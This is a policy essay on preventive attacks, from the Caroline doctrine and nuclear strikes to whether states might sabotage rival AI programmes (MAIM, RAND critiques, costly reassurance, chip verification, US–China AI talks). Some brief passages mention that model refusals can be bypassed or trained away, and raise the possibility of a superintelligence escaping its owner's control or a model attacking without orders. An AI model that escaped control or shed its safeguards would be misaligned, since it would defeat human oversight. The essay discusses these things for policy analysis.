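International lawyers judge attacks of this kind partly by a standard that came out of a dispute from 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used could be no greater than that need justified.

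The UN Charter of 1945 seems stricter. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state may never strike first, while others think the older right survives when an attack is imminent. A right to attack a danger that is still developing has much less support. In June 2025 President Emmanuel Macron of France said he shared the aim of preventing an Iranian bomb, but that the American strikes had "no legality".

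A latent capability fits Webster's test badly because a state considering an attack has time to deliberate and usually has other means, such as inspection, sanctions or talks. Trump's press secretary argued in June 2025 that Iran posed an imminent threat because it could make a bomb within weeks if it chose to. But Iran would first have had to decide to build the bomb, and then to use it. Her estimate covered only the time from the first decision to a weapon, not the time until an attack, and according to the military chiefs' own summary, even the weapon was months away.

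Rubio came closer to Webster's language in March 2026. He said the United States knew that Israel was about to attack, that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and that the United States had to strike first to reduce its casualties. An Iranian attack may well have been imminent in that sense, but on his account Israel's plan made it so. Almost any preventive attack would pass Webster's test if a state could count its victim's expected retaliation as the danger.

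Supporters of a looser test reply that Webster was writing about a steamer, and that a state facing nuclear weapons cannot wait until a missile is on the launch pad. In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments also consider how likely and how large an attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to stop it. He was writing about armed groups such as terrorists, who already intend to attack.

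The last-chance argument is strongest for Syria, because Israel would have found it much harder to bomb the reactor once it was running. By waiting, Israel would have lost its last easy chance to stop Syria from making plutonium, but it would still have had many chances to prevent a nuclear attack. It could have deterred Syria from using a bomb, as nuclear states have deterred one another for decades. Anyone who rejects this because they think an enemy's leaders cannot be deterred is relying on a judgement about intent.

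In *A More Secure World* (2004), a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General considered a nearly identical case, a state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel treated this as a real but not imminent threat and concluded that a government with good evidence should take that evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force before a threat becomes imminent. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request, and a government that expects a veto has little reason to reveal its evidence first.

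## Whether the same reasoning would justify attacking AI programmes

Nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked before any of the three countries had a nuclear weapon. Some writers on AI expect rivals likewise to sabotage or bomb leading AI programmes before they produce a weapon. Their argument depends less on what State B wants now than on what it could do later, when others might be unable to stop it.

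### The commitment problem

A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future power against its neighbours, and may mean it, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A declining state knows this, so it may prefer to fight early, while it can still win. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and usually trace the formal version to James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

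Suppose, for illustration, that two states divide something worth 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war costs each side 10. State A would win 70 per cent of the time today but only 30 per cent of the time tomorrow, because State B will have better AI by then. State A's prospects are:

Fight today: 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

Wait, at best: 100 + (0.3 × 100 − 10) = 120

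The figure for waiting assumes that State B gives up its whole share today. Tomorrow State B will offer only 20, because State A could get no more than that by fighting. State A therefore fights, although both sides would prefer a bargain that gave State A 100 today and 40 tomorrow. State A would get 140 instead of 130, and State B would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. The bargain fails because State B can't credibly promise to hand over 40 tomorrow when 20 would be enough to keep the peace.

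Small changes to the figures reverse the result.

| Assumption | Fight today | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
| State A's chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 per cent, and war costs each side 10 | 130 | 120 |
| The chance falls only to 50 per cent | 130 | 140 |
| The chance falls to 30 per cent, but war costs each side 100 | 40 | 100 |

An early attack makes sense only if the shift in power is large and the attacker can bear the losses of war. This reasoning also assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently, which is doubtful for an attack on an AI programme.

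This calculation does not include State B's present intentions. State A fears what State B's leaders, or their successors, might want once they are stronger. This fear is a better reason to act on capability than a suspicion that State B is hiding a weapons programme, but the same reasoning applies to any country that is catching up, including a friendly one.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could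 destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

They argue that states would act when a rival raced towards superintelligence, without waiting for a weapon, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it lost control. State A would want to stop State B's project even if it fully trusted State B's leaders, because good intentions would not prevent them from accidentally losing control.

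Hendrycks and colleagues think this would keep the peace, because no state gains by starting a project to dominate the others if it expects its rivals to disable that project. They also think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the threat already exists whether or not governments have announced it.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

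- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three percentages gives about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the whole prediction to fail.

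Delaney also notes that if American leaders expected China to attack and themselves to back down, their best choice might be not to race visibly. A threat meant to stop a race could therefore drive it into secret facilities instead, as the raid on Osirak may have done with Iraq's nuclear work.

### The RAND critics

Soon after the proposal appeared, three RAND analysts questioned whether MAIM could work and whether it would be safe (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Mazarr has since restated their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

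They see no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear strike is a single event, whereas Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even the most natural candidate, the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research, arrives gradually. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had already nearly doubled the speed of research inside Anthropic, and no government is known to have treated that as grounds for sabotage.

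Delaney reports a counterargument that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot. This argument is only partly convincing, because a pilot knows when he has crossed a border, while a company that buys another 10,000 chips may have no idea that a foreign government regards the new total as enough to justify an attack.

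Their second objection is that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. State A can test State B's published models and estimate how far they lag, but the decision to attack would depend on the unpublished ones. Delaney points out that tracking a technology is much easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power, so even perfect spying would leave uncertainty.

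The third objection is that there are too many targets. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is now very concentrated and would take years to protect. Both may be right, because a country might need only a few sites to train its best model but have hundreds that could train a slightly worse one.

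Mazarr's most damaging objection is probably that the Cold War analogy is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being constantly ready to strike first. Each would study the other's AI for signs of danger, and each could easily misread them. The three critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state might also conclude that it was safest to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it, so the threat of attack could speed up the race.

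Delaney suggests that, to make the threat credible, people who favour MAIM over an American race might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and less than the best available cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside. But weaker security would also help thieves and terrorists, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is partly about keeping dangerous AI away from them.

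### How likely an attack is

The most systematic attempt to estimate the danger began as a working paper at RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked what makes leaders start preventive wars and applied the answers to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables from the published version in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

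- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect, including how large and how fast it will be
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or bullying by it, is inevitable anyway

The first three closely match the figures in the illustration above. The fourth helps explain why states do not attack every country that is catching up with them. A government that expects a stronger neighbour to leave it alone has nothing to gain from an early war.

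After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the absolute probability of war to be low. They found that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack than a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of the published study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings.

The four variables may explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective. It is also the declining power in the commitment problem, because its monopoly will end when someone else catches up. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a danger it could only guess at. If State A is ahead, the pressure for war may therefore come from its own planners, who will see every improvement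 in State B's models as a threat to their lead.

The danger also depends on what leaders believe. According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and expect the country that gets it first to stay ahead. In *Infinite Potential*, the RAND exercise in which some participants recommended countering China, those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

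Clark sees a dilemma in teaching officials how powerful AI may become. Most people would say that officials should understand this, but those who do may be readier to attack. Analysts face the same problem whenever they write a warning. Keeping leaders ignorant would be worse, because they would learn about the danger in a crisis, with no time to question it. But an analyst who describes a possible advantage as decisive should say how long it might last and what the rival could do about it.

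*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that many such advantages are easy to overstate because armed forces adapt to each other. Even a perfect intelligence would face many of the difficulties that already prevent quick victories in major wars. If policymakers agreed, they would have much less reason to attack early.

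The summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger of unclear size and timing. Sarah Kreps's worry about a long, ambiguous period before AGI is therefore reasonable. Her remedy of a faster and more open race is less reasonable, because it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and the RAND study associates sudden shifts with a higher risk of attack.

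### Nuclear-armed rivals

Israel could bomb Osirak without fearing for its own cities, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other's "ostensibly harmless activity". From outside, training a superintelligence would look much like training a better office assistant. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of a preventive war but leave governments unprepared for other dangers.

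In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely during a visible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improved their successors. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also help turn a crisis over the island into a war.

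Governments are more likely to attack AI facilities when they are already at war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The strikes show that data centres can become targets, but they hardly support MAIM, because the war had already begun.

Whether State A needs to attack depends partly on whether AI could defeat its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence, and that its best ideas would still have to go through procurement and production. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

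The case for attacking is weak whether or not Fearon is right that State A's nuclear weapons will still protect it after State B develops superintelligence. If he is right, State A has no need to attack first. If he is wrong, State A may lose that protection one day, but State B's nuclear weapons work today and could destroy State A's cities in reply. An attack would make sense only if State A were nearly certain that its deterrent was about to fail and that State B would then use its advantage, and thought State B would not retaliate.

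State B's leaders also have a selfish reason not to race. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. A single country would gain a decisive lead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which is when the AI would be hardest to control. State A could make this argument to State B without threatening anyone.

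### What carries over from the nuclear cases

One similarity is the pressure to act before it is too late. Israel wanted to destroy Syria's reactor before it started up, and State A might want to stop a model before State B finished training it.

The main technical difference between a reactor and an AI model is that the model can be copied. Bombing a reactor stops it from producing plutonium, but bombing a data centre does not destroy a finished model if a copy exists elsewhere. A model already exists by the time it crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, so an attack would have to come earlier, when State A had even less evidence of what the model could do. A threshold crossing would therefore be a poor trigger for an attack even if it reliably indicated danger.

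An attack could still slow the training of the next model, but probably not for long. Suppose State A destroyed nine-tenths of State B's chips and State B never replaced them. State B could train the same model again once better methods had cut the computing required by a factor of ten. At the rates Barnett cites, from threefold to sixtyfold a year, this would take between about seven months and just over two years. State B would still fall behind countries that kept their chips, but the attack would not permanently deny it any particular ability.

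State B could also make itself harder to attack by spreading its computing over more sites. The RAND study recommends dispersed, well-protected and redundant data centres to make preventive attacks less tempting. A state can do this without giving up any of its AI, whereas Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor that they could not easily replace. But if both countries protected their data centres, each would know less about what the other was training.

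Such an attack would not meet the rule for when a measure is worth taking. The earlier example assumed that attacking State B's laboratories would avert half of a loss of 100. If copied models and dispersed chips reduced the share averted to a fifth, the benefit would be at most 20. If State A's loss from a nuclear war would be 10,000, a 0.2 per cent chance that the attack would start one would cancel that benefit.

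Supporters of MAIM would reject the figure of 100, because they think that a hostile or uncontrolled superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war. If the loss were 10,000, the attack would avert 2,000, and State A could accept nearly a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war. But that calculation assumes that the catastrophe is certain without an attack. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the benefit would fall back to 20. State A would need strong evidence that a disaster was likely, and it cannot get that evidence from its estimates of State B's capability.

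Covert sabotage would be cheaper than bombing, and states already break into each other's networks. But sabotage would delay the programme less, and State B might reasonably mistake it for the start of a larger attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, although he admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

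## Reassuring a rival about AI capability

State B's leaders know their own intentions, which State A has to guess. Suppose State B has no weapons programme, but State A is searching for one and some of its officials have begun to talk about sabotage. State B can deny having a programme, but State A will give the denial little weight, because State B would say the same thing if it had a secret one.

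### Promises that cost something

A denial would be more convincing if a hostile state would find it too costly to copy. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could use such costly signals to convince rivals that it would not destroy them as independent states, even if AI gave it the power to. Their reasoning applies equally to State B. They distinguish four kinds of signal by when the state bears the cost and whether keeping its promise reduces that cost.

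| Signal | When the state pays | What it saves by keeping its promise | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The whole cost | The president publicly vows to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow |
| Sunk cost | Now | Nothing | The government spends heavily on research into making models refuse weapons work |
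| Installment cost | Later, often every year | Nothing | The government runs a permanent office that audits how its armed forces use AI |
| Reducible cost | Now | Some or all of the cost, which it gets back | The government moves many of its AI chips to a neutral country, which could seize them if it attacked anyone |

Sunk costs can make a threat believable, because a state that mobilises troops in a crisis spends money that a bluffer might not want to spend. They work badly for reassurance, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless. Installment costs have the same flaw. Research into making models follow rules is a particularly weak signal, since developers want it anyway.

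Suppose an aggressive State B expects to gain 60 by conquering State A once its AI is good enough. If it spends 10 on research to look peaceful, it still gains 50 overall, so State A learns nothing from the spending. If it deposits chips worth 80 that it would forfeit by attacking, it would lose 20 overall from an attack, so even an aggressive State B would keep a promise not to attack. A public vow could have the same effect only if State B would lose more than 60 by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that it would, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if their own country benefits.

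### When power outgrows the promise

AI could also make a state so strong that today's penalties no longer restrain it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If better AI raised State B's gain from conquest from 60 to 600, losing chips worth 80 would no longer deter it. If State B no longer needed other countries, they could not punish it by refusing to trade. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

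They think chips are promising because a state can keep using them remotely while another country holds them. The deposit can therefore stay in place indefinitely, whereas a state that got a money deposit back on an agreed date could attack the next day. A strong enough State B might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host country and State A at the same time. State B could also keep copies of its finished models at home, so it would mainly risk its ability to train new models and to run old ones at large scale.

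American policy currently makes such a deposit harder for China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department acted in November to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China could hardly reassure Washington by keeping its chips in a third country if Washington was trying to stop China from using them there.

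The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change after it makes a promise. State B can reduce the problem by giving more people a say in any decision to attack. For the United States, Patell and Guest propose requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. They would also tighten the exceptions that let a president hide a covert action from most members of the congressional intelligence committees.

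Such laws can miss attacks by AI-designed weapons if they are worded too narrowly. One American bill, which never passed, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. Had it passed, a president might not have had to consult anyone about an attack by AI-designed weapons that lasted only an afternoon. New rules for such weapons could also alarm rivals, who might conclude that the weapons were nearly ready.

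A new leader could repeal the rules, but rivals would probably notice and have some time to react. They would have much less warning if one person controlled the country's legislature.

### Giving up the ability to attack

A state could go further and make itself unable to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI that lacks the skills to design decisive weapons, or AI that has those skills but refuses to use them no matter who asks. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty.

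Nobody can make such a guarantee reliable yet. Users have often gotten models to do things their developers had forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Rivals would also have to be sure that there was no secret unrestricted model. Even a state whose models stay within their restrictions could end up with a dangerous technology, as when oceanographers find a way to track submarines. A restricted model might also help build an unrestricted successor.

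Patell and Guest discuss two more speculative ideas, active shields and automatic degradation. Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the state that owns the weapons. Under automatic degradation, a state would arrange for some of its own key assets to lock or destroy themselves if it struck first. A faulty sensor could trigger this when the state had attacked nobody, so few governments are likely to agree to it.

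State B has a simpler way to reassure State A about biological weapons. It can build no more production capacity than its vaccine makers need and let foreigners visit its plants. It would keep its AI and its scientists, but State A would have fairly good evidence that the slow, physical steps toward a weapon had not begun.

### Why partial reassurance can be enough

In practice, State A would be unsure whether AI will give State B decisive power and whether State B wants to use it. If State A were certain of both, all these measures would look inadequate. Patell and Guest argue that State A's uncertainty makes its fears easier to calm, because State B only has to keep them below the level at which State A would start a war.

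Suppose State A's analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country decisive power. If it can, they think there is a 50 per cent chance that State B will get that power first, and then a 40 per cent chance that State B will use it to destroy State A. The overall danger is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

If State A would attack whenever it put the danger above 8 per cent, State B would have to lower the 40 per cent figure only to just under 32 per cent. But if State A were certain that State B was about to gain decisive power, State B would have to lower the figure to under 8 per cent.

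The reassurance may also be needed only temporarily, because a rival that expects to catch up, as China might with its eight-month lag, has to trust the leader only until it does. Most of the weapons that worry State A would also give State B much less than decisive power. If State B had a new cyber tool, for example, it would still need trading partners, so it would still have something to lose by breaking a promise.

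### Declarations about biology

State B's leaders can't show State A what they are thinking, so they will mostly offer to show what their country is doing. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried this since 1986, when they agreed to exchange declarations every year. They expanded the forms in 1991. Each government is supposed to list its highest-security laboratories, biological defence programme, vaccine plants and any offensive work since 1946, and to report unusual outbreaks of disease.

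Members face no penalty for ignoring this commitment. For decades, fewer than half submitted a declaration in a typical year, though the share has lately risen to a little over half of roughly 190 members. Only a few dozen governments publish their declarations, and the rest restrict them to other members. A small support unit in Geneva collects the declarations but does not check them. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange, in 1987, while its Biopreparat programme was still developing weapons. The United States later left some secret biodefence projects out of its declarations.

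Honest declarations still give foreign analysts a useful baseline. If State B has listed the same four high-security laboratories for ten years and satellite images show a fifth, State A can ask about that specific laboratory.

Some governments also invite foreign experts to visit. In November 2018 Georgia hosted experts from more than a dozen countries at the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a public health laboratory built with American money. Russia had accused the laboratory of weapons work. The visitors reported nothing that conflicted with its peaceful purpose, but Russia had declined an invitation to attend.

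A government can also ignore what its own visitors find. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, toured American sites with a Soviet team. He writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he saw no sign of an offensive programme but that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

The convention gives no international inspectorate the right to enter biological laboratories. Members spent more than six years negotiating a system of compulsory declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets.

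### What inspectors could show about Iran

Nuclear inspectors have much stronger powers. Iran had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measured it and took samples from the plants. In early 2023 they found particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7 per cent, well above the 60 per cent Iran had declared. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the agency later dropped its questions about the particles.

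While they had access, the inspectors could report how much declared uranium Iran had and whether any was missing. They could not tell from the uranium whether Iran was planning a bomb, hedging, or collecting something to trade away in negotiations. The agency learned more about intent from documents and interviews, but it was 2015 before it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, 12 years earlier.

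Regular measurements still gave other governments a reason to wait, but that reason had weakened by 2025, when Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb between two monthly checks.

### The price of openness

The sites that Israel and the United States bombed included those that Iran had opened to inspectors, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of having helped the attackers. Whether or not the accusation was fair, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman had already described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) how an inspection open enough to show that a state is keeping its promise may also show its enemies how to attack it.

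One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government resisted United Nations inspectors partly because it feared the access the inspectors wanted could help the United States overthrow it. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if:

Openness needed to reassure the rival ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow

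Suppose State A insists on inspecting 60 per cent of State B's large data centres, while State B thinks that an enemy who knew the layout of more than 40 per cent could cripple its AI. They cannot agree, even though State B is innocent and both governments want a deal. If State B spread its chips over more sites, it might safely show 70 per cent. Or State A might accept 30 per cent if better instruments let it learn more from each visit.

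AI's low distinguishability makes this trade-off severe. An inspector with access to a model's weights might even be able to steal the model.

### Ways to check a rival's AI

Many proposals for checking AI try to answer an inspector's question without revealing the secrets behind the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews dozens of them. The simplest is for each country to declare its AI chips and let inspectors count them and set up cameras, so that no chip can leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a developer can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites.

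A chip could also report its own location. It would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. No inspector would have to enter the building. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

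Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample of it in a place that both countries trust. Suppose the data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 6.9 million. If a forbidden training run needed 2 million chip-hours, the 300,000 unaccounted for in one month would not be enough, but seven months' worth would be. Better training methods would shorten that time.

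Hardware guarantees would do some of this checking automatically. A secure processor beside each chip would record the contents of the chip's memory or limit which other chips it could exchange data with, and the casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still quoted an estimate that the technology might need several years.

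When a state shares test results, its rival needs proof that the tested model is the one in use. Some chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-funded state.

| Measure | What it could show | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and inspected chips | Capability to train and run models | Not between rivals, though inspectors could start quickly if governments let them in |
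| Hardware guarantees | Use, such as whether chips are training a large model | Still in development |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Capability of the models they see, and perhaps how staff use them | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them |
| Shared test results | Capability of the tested model | Companies publish some; the United States expects to exchange testing methods with China |
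| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Use, and sometimes intent | Long established in other fields, but not part of any AI agreement between rivals |

Only the last row offers much evidence of intent, and that evidence depends on people willing to talk, as Pasechnik did about the Soviet programme. Chip checks might reveal a huge new training run, so they would help to calm fears of superintelligence. But like chip counts, they would miss a small weapons laboratory running a downloaded model.

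### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mainly to talk. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, but the announcement gave no date for the channel to open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was also unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose.

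VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the dialogue could build some confidence but that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

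A working channel would be most useful if one of State B's models attacked something without orders. State B could tell State A that the attack was an accident before State A treated it as deliberate. State A would be more likely to believe this if State B also handed over technical records, but those records might reveal how the model worked. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

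On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a speech on the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

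Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten promise does little to constrain either side, because each can later dispute what it promised. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so a Chinese analyst could quote him to support either view of American intentions.

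*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next formal exchange. On 24 November, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common requirements would make it easier for each country to interpret the other's safety reports, although they would not cover models that a government kept secret.

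For now, companies may be able to offer more reassurance than their governments. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see models before release and learn how staff use them. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and American officials would probably distrust those chosen by a Chinese one. A joint team would be more convincing, but the two governments might not let each other's experts into laboratories they regard as strategic assets.
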